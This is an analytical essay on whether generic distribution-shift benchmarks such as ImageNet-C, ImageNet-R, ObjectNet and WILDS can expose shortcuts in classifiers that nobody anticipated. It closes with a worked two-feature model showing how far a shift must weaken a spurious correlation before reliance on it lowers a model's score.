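# Can generic distribution-shift benchmarks detect shortcuts nobody anticipated?

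## Shortcuts and the case for testing models on shifted data

A distribution-shift benchmark is a set of test data that differs from the data used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers mostly use such benchmarks to measure how well a model copes with new conditions. Many also read the results as evidence of whether the model solves the task as its makers intended or relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer during training. This second use would be valuable if it worked for cues that nobody had thought of, since nobody tests for those directly. Judging whether it works requires some concepts from the study of classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several categories.

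### Cows on grass

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures show green pasture and most of its camel pictures show desert, so the network sorts by landscape and fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. The example has a small basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For the two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five labels included "mammal" in one case and no animal in the other.

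Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but Beery and her co-authors also measured how a classifier performs in new places, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that a passing animal sets off. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. In 2018, its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, pairing them with images from the Serengeti to study recognition across regions.

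An ordinary test would not have exposed the cow classifier. Suppose that nine in ten cows stand on pasture and nine in ten camels in desert. A rule based only on the landscape then gets 90% of the training pictures right. Researchers usually shuffle the whole collection and hold back a random part for testing, so the test pictures have the same pattern and the rule scores about 90% again. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". It destroys the information about how the data vary from one source to another, which could be used to tell a stable pattern from an accidental one.

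In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but not in the wider conditions where the model is meant to work. It relies on a spurious feature, which is an input feature, like the pasture, that goes with the label in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. A core feature, like the shape of the animal, is linked to the label across the conditions of interest. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) use the example of sorting land birds from water birds, and note that for someone who instead wanted to sort them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance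 the spurious one.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error on the training data. This objective does not favour core features, and it can favour spurious ones. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X₁ has variance σ², the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and a by-product X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). At σ² = 10, the by-product gets a weight of about 0.91 and the cause about 0.09.

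The rule that mixes both inputs would do better on an ID test, with a mean squared error of about 0.91, compared with 10 for the rule that uses only the cause. But if something later disturbs X₂ without affecting Y, the mixed rule's error can grow without limit, while the causal rule's error stays the same.

In other cases the training data favour neither the shortcut nor the intended solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe underspecification, in which training leaves open several solutions with equal ID accuracy but different OOD behaviour. They produced 100 versions of one language model that differed only in their random seeds, and trained each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on the ordinary test sets, but varied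 far more on most of the special tests. On a test that targets known shortcuts, a version's rank had almost no relation to its rank on the ordinary test (a correlation of 0.07). So two models with the same design, data and score can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut.

Many current models first go through pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before any particular task. Some then do zero-shot prediction, performing a task without training on examples from that task's own dataset. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned to match images with their accompanying texts. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the closest. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific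 to a dataset it never trained on, but they noted in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data. Pretraining therefore makes ID and OOD harder to distinguish, because images unlike one model's training data may resemble those of another model trained on much of the web.

### Targeted tests and generic benchmarks

The direct way to catch a shortcut is a targeted test, which changes or removes one named cue to see whether predictions depend on it. For example, one could cut a cow out of a pasture photo, paste it onto a beach, and compare the model's predictions for the two images. The result is easy to interpret, but someone must first suspect that the model relies on the pasture. Steinmann and colleagues conclude that such detection methods generally need domain expertise to choose the change. Even that expertise may not be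 enough, because the spurious features that neural networks use include fine-grained image patterns that people can hardly see, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

A generic shift benchmark is an OOD test set that nobody built to break one named cue of the model under test. ImageNet-C, for instance, adds blur, noise and other damage to pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ObjectNet consists of new photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The hope is that such a benchmark could serve as a hypothesis-free test, one that would expose reliance on a cue without anyone having to name the cue first. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

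1. A shortcut depends on a link between a spurious feature and the label that holds in the training data, and so in an ID test set, but tends to fail elsewhere.
2. Data from another source, or data that someone has altered, will break some of these links.
3. A model that relied on a broken link will make more mistakes on those data.
4. A fall in accuracy between the ID and the OOD test therefore reveals reliance on a shortcut, even if nobody can say which.

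The first step is close to a definition, and the third is plausible whenever a model relies heavily on the shortcut. The problem is the move from the second step to the conclusion. By definition, every shortcut fails on some shifted data, but a single shifted dataset may not make every shortcut fail.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates both the appeal of the argument and this gap. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least two other rules would also have passed the ID test, namely recognising the shape and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). An OOD set that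 varied only the sizes would expose a network that counted pixels, but not one that relied on location, as this one did.

### Who recommended it

Geirhos and colleagues made the most influential case for OOD testing on these grounds. They urged researchers to make it standard practice, and hoped that a simple and effective OOD procedure might one day replace ID testing. In their view, a good OOD test has a clear distribution shift, has a well-defined intended solution, and is hard for most current models. Their encouraging examples include ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, as well as tests that put known cues in conflict. None of the three conditions requires the shift to separate a spurious feature from the label, so a test could meet them all simply by being hard.

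Others gave the same rationale with more reservations. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) observe that OOD tests are worth having because random splits put the same spurious correlations into both training and test data. But their paper is mainly a warning, based on an image question-answering benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Most published methods exploited knowledge of how the benchmark's makers had built the split, and answering at random beat the best of them on some question types. Steinmann and colleagues write that comparing results on original and shifted data can help to detect shortcuts, which they call "potential" sources of a fall in performance.

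D'Amour and colleagues also recommend three kinds of stress test beyond the ID score: comparisons between subgroups, tests on shifted data, and "contrastive" tests that modify single inputs. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a clinical study, repeats both the list and the call to look beyond test performance. But D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, and they preferred tests built for each application to a standard set of benchmarks.

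### What a hypothesis-free test would be worth

On a reliabilist view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, so a model's accuracy could be enough to justify trusting its output. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, replies that a model can be reliable and still be right for the wrong reason. His example is a Covid detector that relies partly on the empty space above a patient's shoulders in an X-ray. He argues that its users may hold justified and true beliefs but lack knowledge, because slightly different circumstances could easily have made those beliefs false. Reliabilists can answer that reliability is more than a track record. *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats it as a propensity to produce true outputs, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts stress-testing among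 the practices that support a claim of reliability. But someone must still decide which conditions to test. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) holds that reliabilism is inadequate for rigorous science unless it takes in information about the nature and source of a model's errors. If high accuracy does not show that a model relies on the right features, a test that did show this without targeting a particular shortcut would remove the need for a theory of how the model might go wrong.

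### Detection, attribution and identification

The claim that generic benchmarks expose unanticipated shortcuts combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs.

A shifted benchmark can detect a shortcut only if the shift lowers the performance of a model that uses it. Blurring a picture of a cow in a meadow leaves the meadow green, so a classifier that relies on the landscape may lose little accuracy. Training methods that try to remove shortcuts have a similar requirement. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. The paper's experiments vary the strength of these correlations on purpose, which requires already knowing what they are.

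Conversely, a fall in accuracy may come from harder or noisier images rather than a shortcut, and it can be hard to tell which. Memorised backgrounds, for example, may not fully explain the doubled error in the camera-trap study. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, which removed most of the background, the error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. The gap in percentage points was about half as large as with the full pictures, but the proportional increase was larger (140% against 115%). The pictures also have problems such as poor light, motion blur and animals half hidden by bushes, any of which could be worse at some locations than at others.

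Statistical methods can divide up a fall, though not quite along the required line. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the training distribution P and the target distribution Q by way of a shared distribution S, which concentrates on inputs common to both. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's expected errors on input x under P and Q, then

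E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first bracket reflects a larger share of familiar but hard examples, the second a changed relation between input and label, and the third examples that were rare or absent in training. When the inputs are whole photographs, a broken shortcut would usually fall in the third bracket. A photograph of a cow on a beach is still correctly labeled "cow", but it is unfamiliar, as are many pictures that involve no shortcut. The method also lets an analyst replace the full input with a chosen feature, such as the background, but this requires the analyst to name the cue first.

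Later work has not solved the problem. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) leaves analyzing images and text directly to future research. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress that the same shift can come from a changed population or a fault in the data pipeline, and that detecting the shift does not show how it affects the model.

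Identification means using the fall in accuracy to work out which cue the model used. Average scores are poorly suited to this, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend contrastive tests for finer detail. In 2021, Radford and colleagues, who made CLIP, fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's training data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, while average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations, and wrote that they had no confident answer. Even if they had been sure that it did, they could not have told from the seven scores which correlations were involved.

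### Spurious features that do no harm

A spurious feature in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue that such a feature is harmful only if it makes the label easier for the particular model to predict than it would be without the spurious link. They stacked two small pictures into one image. The lower picture was the core feature, and the upper one was a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly in training. When the lower pictures were coats and dresses and the upper ones were handwritten digits, a standard image network scored 99.95% on ID data but 50.75%, about chance, after they blanked out the digits. When the upper pictures were aeroplanes and cars, which are harder to learn than the clothes, it scored 99.12% on ID data and 98.95% with the upper pictures blanked out. The ID scores were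 nearly the same in both cases, so they did not reveal the shortcut.

Whether a spurious feature does harm also depends on the model's design. In another of their examples, the position of a white patch reveals the label. A network that is sensitive to position learns to use the patch, while one that ignores position does not. So an unchanged score on a shifted test set could mean either that the model never used the spurious features in its training data or that the shift did not alter the one it uses.

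## What the benchmarks change and what their makers assumed

Discussions of generic shift benchmarks often return to ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and WILDS. Their makers released them in 2019 and 2020, and the first models scored on them are weak by 2026 standards. Those scores are still worth knowing because the makers also explained why accuracy fell, and their explanations include guesses about which cues the models used.

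### ImageNet-C: the same photographs, damaged

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by using programs to simulate common kinds of damage to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. There are 15 kinds in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

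Some kinds of damage hide more than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(f, s, c) is the share of pictures that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, then

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

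and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 kinds, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on the undamaged pictures, so it reflects how much accuracy the network loses and not how much it has left.

The two measures showed different amounts of progress. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a standard network of the late 2010s, error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. But the relative mCE of ResNet-50 was 105, which means that its accuracy dropped slightly more on damaged pictures than AlexNet's had. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption "in itself" had barely changed.

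The benchmark's makers hoped it would lead to networks that "do not rely on spurious correlations", but nothing in its construction singles out such correlations. Noise or fog covers the whole image, so it weakens any cue that depends on fine detail, whether in the object or its surroundings. It doesn't change the object's position, its background, the objects near it or the camera angle. Coarser textures may also survive, which later studies tested directly.

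The mCE can also improve for different reasons. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a step that evens out local contrast before a picture reaches ResNet-50, and briefly retrained the network on such pictures. The mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, but there is no obvious reason this would make a network less dependent on, say, typical backgrounds. When they instead trained a ResNet-50 partly on photographs repainted in artistic styles, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture, the mCE fell to 69.3. The score fell in both cases, though plausibly only the second change removed a shortcut.

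The main assumption behind the design is that doing well on these corruptions should indicate "general robustness gains", because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. But Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the benchmark's corruptions, and they cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. Performance on the 15 types of corruption may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the background changes.

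### ImageNet-R: the same objects, drawn and sewn

ImageNet's labellers had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R (R for renditions), a set of 30,000 images of the kinds those instructions excluded, showing objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The makers searched mostly on Flickr, with terms such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, picked out the images that showed the right object, and graduate students checked their selections. The makers favoured classes with plenty of renditions (strawberries are easier to find than radiators) and avoided classes that people would struggle to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

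The metric is the plain error rate, compared with the error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

ImageNet-R bears on the hypothesis that convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition, rely too much on texture. A cartoon cat keeps its outline but has no fur, and *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the set as emphasising shape over texture. Hendrycks and colleagues read their results as support for the hypothesis, since networks did badly on renditions and did better after training on heavily distorted pictures. But even with their best combination of distortions, ResNet-50 still misclassified 53.2% of the renditions. Either the network still relied on texture, or something else about renditions also caused errors. An origami figure differs from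 a photograph in colour, proportion and detail as well as in texture, and the benchmark changes all of these together.

Some spurious links probably remain in the shifted images. An artist who draws a lighthouse may well draw the sea next to it, so a classifier that has learned to associate the two could still benefit.

The results also show why the size of a drop in accuracy can mislead. One network had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a model to small distortions designed to fool it. In the main comparison, it had the highest error rate on renditions (68.6%) but the smallest gap between that rate and its error rate on ordinary photographs (43.5 percentage points, compared with 56.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50). The gap was small because the network also got 25.1% of the ordinary photographs wrong.

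A larger network's error rate on ImageNet-R was 57.5% after ordinary training and 24.2% when it was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram-trained model. This doubt applies even more to models trained on much of the web.

### ObjectNet: new photographs with the usual habits removed

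Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app named an object without showing an example, to avoid steering people towards a particular kind of chair or teapot. It then assigned a random room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, with an animated box to show how to turn the object. The makers checked all 95,824 pictures the workers sent in and kept 50,000, which cover 313 classes. Many of the rejected pictures showed an object on a screen, taken by workers who did not own the real thing.

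ObjectNet is only a test set. Its makers forbid training on it and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that copies are easier to trace if they leak into training data.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for instance, classified 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about as large.

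Barbu and colleagues explicitly hypothesise that networks exploit the usual places, poses and camera angles of objects in online photographs. To show that these regularities explain the fall in accuracy, they ranked the backgrounds within each class from easiest to hardest for ResNet-152, averaged the ranked results over classes, and did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They add that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level under the favourable conditions alone.

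This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking backgrounds by accuracy produces a gap even if the background makes no difference to the network. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per background. At an accuracy of around 30%, chance alone would put roughly ten points or more between the best and worst of four backgrounds. Choosing the favourable conditions after seeing the scores has the same problem.

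Barbu and colleagues' other argument holds up better. On 11 other datasets, retraining a network on eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. They made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on it. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. So ObjectNet's difficulty is not just a quirk of its pictures that a network can quickly learn, but this does not show that background, rotation and viewpoint cause it.

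Two later papers proposed another cause for the fall in accuracy. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that Barbu and colleagues gave the networks whole scenes with several objects in them, although the networks' task was to name a single object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that accuracy may have fallen merely because the networks were trained on individual objects. For that study, researchers drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes to test networks on the objects alone. Barbu and colleagues had described many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, but they also say that they gave workers no instructions about clutter. If this objection is right, some of the fall comes from a factor that the makers never set out to vary and that is not necessarily a shortcut. For example, a network that answers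 "toaster" when the photographer meant the mug beside it may have recognised both objects.

Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations remain. People hold some objects more often than others, some classes tend to have particular colours, and some objects are hard to turn, so pose is still partly predictive of class. Every picture also shows an indoor scene, with an object small enough to move and safe to handle.

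### WILDS: new hospitals, cameras, regions and authors

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten existing datasets from science, medicine and online services, and splits each one along a boundary that matters in practice. Every example is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide. Some datasets test models on domains that do not occur in training. Others use the same domains for training and testing, but score the model on the domain where it does worst. Several combine the two. The smallest dataset has 6,515 examples and the largest 539,502. The first results, for models trained with ordinary ERM, were as follows:

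| Dataset and task | What changes in the test | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: name the animal in a camera-trap picture | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: find tumour tissue on a slide | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: tell which genetic treatment cells received | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
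| GlobalWheat: locate wheat heads | Country | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Identity groups mentioned | Average (ID) or worst-group (OOD) accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: classify land use from satellite pictures | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite pictures | Country | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |
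| Amazon: predict the stars in a product review | Reviewer | Average (ID) or 10th-percentile (OOD) accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150: complete computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The choice of measure affects how large a fall appears. For the camera traps, Koh and colleagues use macro F1, which weights every species equally, because rare species matter most to conservation. Macro F1 fell by 16 points, while average accuracy over all pictures fell by about four, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

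WILDS did more than the other benchmarks to rule out that its test data were simply harder. For Camelyon17, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine raised accuracy from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity explains a good part of the drop in accuracy at that hospital. The experiment doesn't show which feature was unfamiliar, but earlier studies of similar slides suggest differences in the dyes that hospitals use to stain tissue.

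Koh and colleagues chose datasets by three criteria. The shift had to be relevant to real use. The training data had to cover several domains, with labels, so that a better method would have something to learn from. And standard models had to do substantially worse on the shifted data. The falls in the table therefore don't measure how often realistic shifts expose a weakness, because shifts that didn't expose one were left out. Koh and colleagues had also tried splitting Amazon reviews by product category and by date, and Yelp reviews by user and by date, but many of these splits caused only modest falls. In data on police stops in New York, they found large differences in accuracy between racial groups and between places. But training on the groups and places with the worst results did not help, so they attributed the differences to noisier data rather than the shift.

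Koh and colleagues also made selections within datasets. They chose the test hospital in Camelyon17 because its slides looked the most distinctive. Accuracy was 70.3% there and 84.9% at another hospital outside the training set, though part of the difference arose because they used that other hospital to decide when to stop training. Someone who had tested only at the more ordinary-looking hospital would have judged the same models much less harshly.

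A test of this kind also depends on which domains somebody recorded. Koh and colleagues describe the training and test data as two mixtures of the same set of domains,

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of the data in domain d, and the weights q_d say how much of each domain is in the mixture. Only the weights change. If a spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, it predicts the label equally well in any mixture of them, and the test cannot expose a model that uses it. The five hospitals in Camelyon17 are all in the Netherlands, so a habit of Dutch laboratories that happens to mark tumour slides would go unnoticed.

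CivilComments tests the narrowest hypothesis in WILDS and comes close to a targeted test. Earlier studies had found that toxicity classifiers treat mentions of some groups as a sign of abuse. The dataset therefore tracks mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and scores a model by its worst result among them.

### Which cues break and which survive

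Apart from the breakdown in ObjectNet and the work on tissue dyes, the makers did not measure which individual cues their shifts disrupted. The two middle columns below are therefore mostly inferences from how they built each dataset.

| Shift | Cues likely to break | Cues likely to survive | Hypothesis built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C: digital damage | Fine texture and other small detail | Background, neighbouring objects, viewpoint, perhaps coarse texture | Coping with many kinds of damage indicates robustness in general |
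| ImageNet-R: artistic renditions | Natural texture, realistic colour | Outline, customary surroundings | Networks lean on texture, and a picture of a thing in any style deserves the same label |
| ObjectNet: random room, rotation and viewpoint | Typical place, pose and camera angle | Typical colour and material, being held in a hand, anything common to indoor scenes | Place, pose and angle are the habits that networks exploit |
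| WILDS, new cameras | Local scenery, lighting, the animals that frequent one site | Cues that recur at most sites | A model should recognise a species wherever the camera stands |
| WILDS, new hospital | Tissue dyes, scanning equipment | Practices that all the hospitals share | Hospitals differ in the ways that matter |
| WILDS, region and year | Local building styles, the look of a period | Cues that hold everywhere and over time | Geography and date capture the important variation |
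| WILDS, identity groups | Mentions of eight identities | Topic, length, tone, mentions of any other group | Identity terms mislead toxicity classifiers |

### Are these tests free of hypotheses?

None of them is in the strict sense. Each rests on a judgement about which changes leave the right answer as it was. For ImageNet-C the judgement is visible in the definition of corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich give:

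E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

This is the chance that model f gives the label y to a picture x after corruption c, averaged over the corruptions in a set C. Here y is the label of the undamaged picture. Keeping that label is uncontroversial for a slight blur, but less obviously right at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves say that the damage ranges from "negligible to pulverizing".

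ImageNet-R involves a bigger decision, because the instructions for ImageNet had kept drawings out. Counting a network as wrong when it fails on an embroidered lighthouse assumes that the class should have included embroidery. ObjectNet's makers could cite human performance, since seven annotators in a preliminary test recognised about 95% of the objects. In iWildCam, some labels name an animal that is not in the picture. Cameras take pictures in bursts, and some ecologists give every picture in a burst the name of the animal, including frames taken after it has left. A model can get such a frame "right" only by using something other than the animal, so the scores sometimes reward a shortcut. Koh and colleagues note that this noise affects the ID and OOD pictures equally, so it should not distort the gap much.

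Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, expects a robust classifier to keep its predictions under distortions that do not change the meaning of an image. Someone has to say what the meaning is. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, make this requirement precise by separating two kinds of shift. In covariate shift the inputs change, and in concept shift the rule that connects inputs to labels changes. For a model h, they prove that

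test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + covariate shift + concept shift,

where the errors are expected errors on the two distributions. Covariate shift is the largest possible change, between the two sets of inputs, in how much any two models disagree. Concept shift is the disagreement between the two labelling rules, measured on whichever inputs make it smaller. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark has a lot of the first and little of the second, since nobody can blame a model for failing to guess a new labelling rule. By their measurements, iWildCam and FMoW have more concept shift than their own dataset. But they estimate each labelling rule by training a model on the data in question. If that model learns a shortcut, its mistakes elsewhere will look like a change in the rule. So the measurement cannot fully settle whether the labels stayed comparable or the models went wrong.

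The other hypothesis is about which changes are worth testing. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a set of shopfront pictures from Google Street View, on which a network has to name the type of business. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures. The error was 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, 27.7% on pictures from 2017 and 28.3% on pictures from 2018, but 56.7% on pictures from France. Researchers who tested only cameras and dates would have reported a robust model. In WILDS, the satellite classifier showed no difference between regions until Koh and colleagues also tested it on later years. A good score on one shift is therefore weak evidence about another, and people have to choose which shifts to test.

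Defenders of generic benchmarks can reasonably reply that guessing where cues might change, which is all a shifted dataset requires, is much easier than guessing the cue itself, as a targeted test requires. Testing a model at a new hospital can lower its score if it relies on any cue that differs between the hospitals, even if the tester does not know about the difference, such as laboratories using different dyes. Blurring images likewise removes any cue that depends on fine detail, even a pattern too subtle for people to notice. If clutter does lower scores on ObjectNet, that dataset may be another example, since its makers had not planned to test for clutter.

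This breadth also makes a fall in accuracy harder to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that earlier datasets varied time, camera and location together in unspecified ways, which made it hard to decide between rival explanations. They built the shopfront set to change one factor at a time, which made the results easier to interpret but required them to name the factors in advance.

Benchmarks therefore differ in how much they assume about which cues matter. Pasting a cow onto a beach tests one cue, CivilComments tests eight related ones, ObjectNet tests three broad properties of a photograph, and ImageNet-R tests a whole family of visual styles. The hospital split in WILDS assumes less, since it specifies where the variation comes from but not what varies. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a close reproduction of ImageNet's validation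 set that specifies no cue or factor at all. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that accuracy on it was 11–14% lower across many networks, but that a later analysis found statistical biases in how it was built and estimated the drop at 3.6% after correcting for them. A close copy of ImageNet also presumably keeps most of its spurious links, so ImageNetV2 may be one of the benchmarks least able to expose shortcuts, even though it assumes the least about them.

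Another way to avoid guessing at cues is to select images using a model's errors. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used, consists of images that are difficult for a ResNet-50. They note that images solvable by simple spurious cues are especially rare in it. But the selection depends on the errors of one network, so a different model's shortcuts might still work on these images.

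## Theory: when a shifted test set can reveal a shortcut

Shifted test sets differ in how much of a spurious correlation they preserve. A short calculation shows how much a shift must weaken the correlation before relying on the shortcut hurts a model's score.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose that the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal chances, and that each photograph is described by two numbers. One is a core feature, the animal's shape, and the other is a spurious feature, the landscape. In the training data, the two features are independent and normal given y, each with mean y and variance 1. A classifier multiplies the spurious feature by a weight a, adds the core feature, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive. The weight a measures how much the classifier relies on the landscape.

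The total has mean (1 + a)y and variance 1 + a², so

ID accuracy = Φ((1 + a)/√(1 + a²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now let the test set differ in a single respect, namely that the mean of the spurious feature is r times y. At r = 1 nothing has changed. At r = 0 the landscape carries no information about the animal, and at r = −1 the cows stand in the desert and the camels on pasture. Then

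OOD accuracy = Φ((1 + ra)/√(1 + a²)).

| Weight on the landscape | ID accuracy | OOD, r = 0.8 | OOD, r = 0.5 | OOD, r = 0 | OOD, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| a = 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| a = 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

No other weight gives higher ID accuracy than a = 1, so ordinary training on enough data would settle near it. In practice, the weight also depends on how many counterexamples the training data contain. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a lower bound on the weight of a spurious feature in a related model. The bound holds only if counterexamples are rare enough, and they must be rarer when the spurious feature's magnitude is smaller.

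At r = 0.8, the classifier that relies most on the landscape gets the best OOD score, so choosing a model by that score would favor the shortcut. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy does grow with reliance on the landscape, from zero for the classifier that ignores it to 1.5 percentage points at a = 0.5 and 2.3 points at a = 1. But the drop indicates the shortcut only because nothing else about the pictures has changed. If the standard deviation of the core feature were 10% larger in the test set, the classifier with no shortcut would also lose 2.3 points.

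The problem is obvious at r = −1, where the classifiers' ranking reverses and the one with the best ID score does no better than chance.

OOD accuracy rises with a until a equals r, then falls. The classifier with equal weights beats the one that ignores the landscape whenever r is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A test set could therefore remove more than half of the spurious link and still rank the classifier that uses the shortcut first. For a classifier with a = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.24, so a test set must weaken the link even further to penalise lighter reliance on the shortcut.

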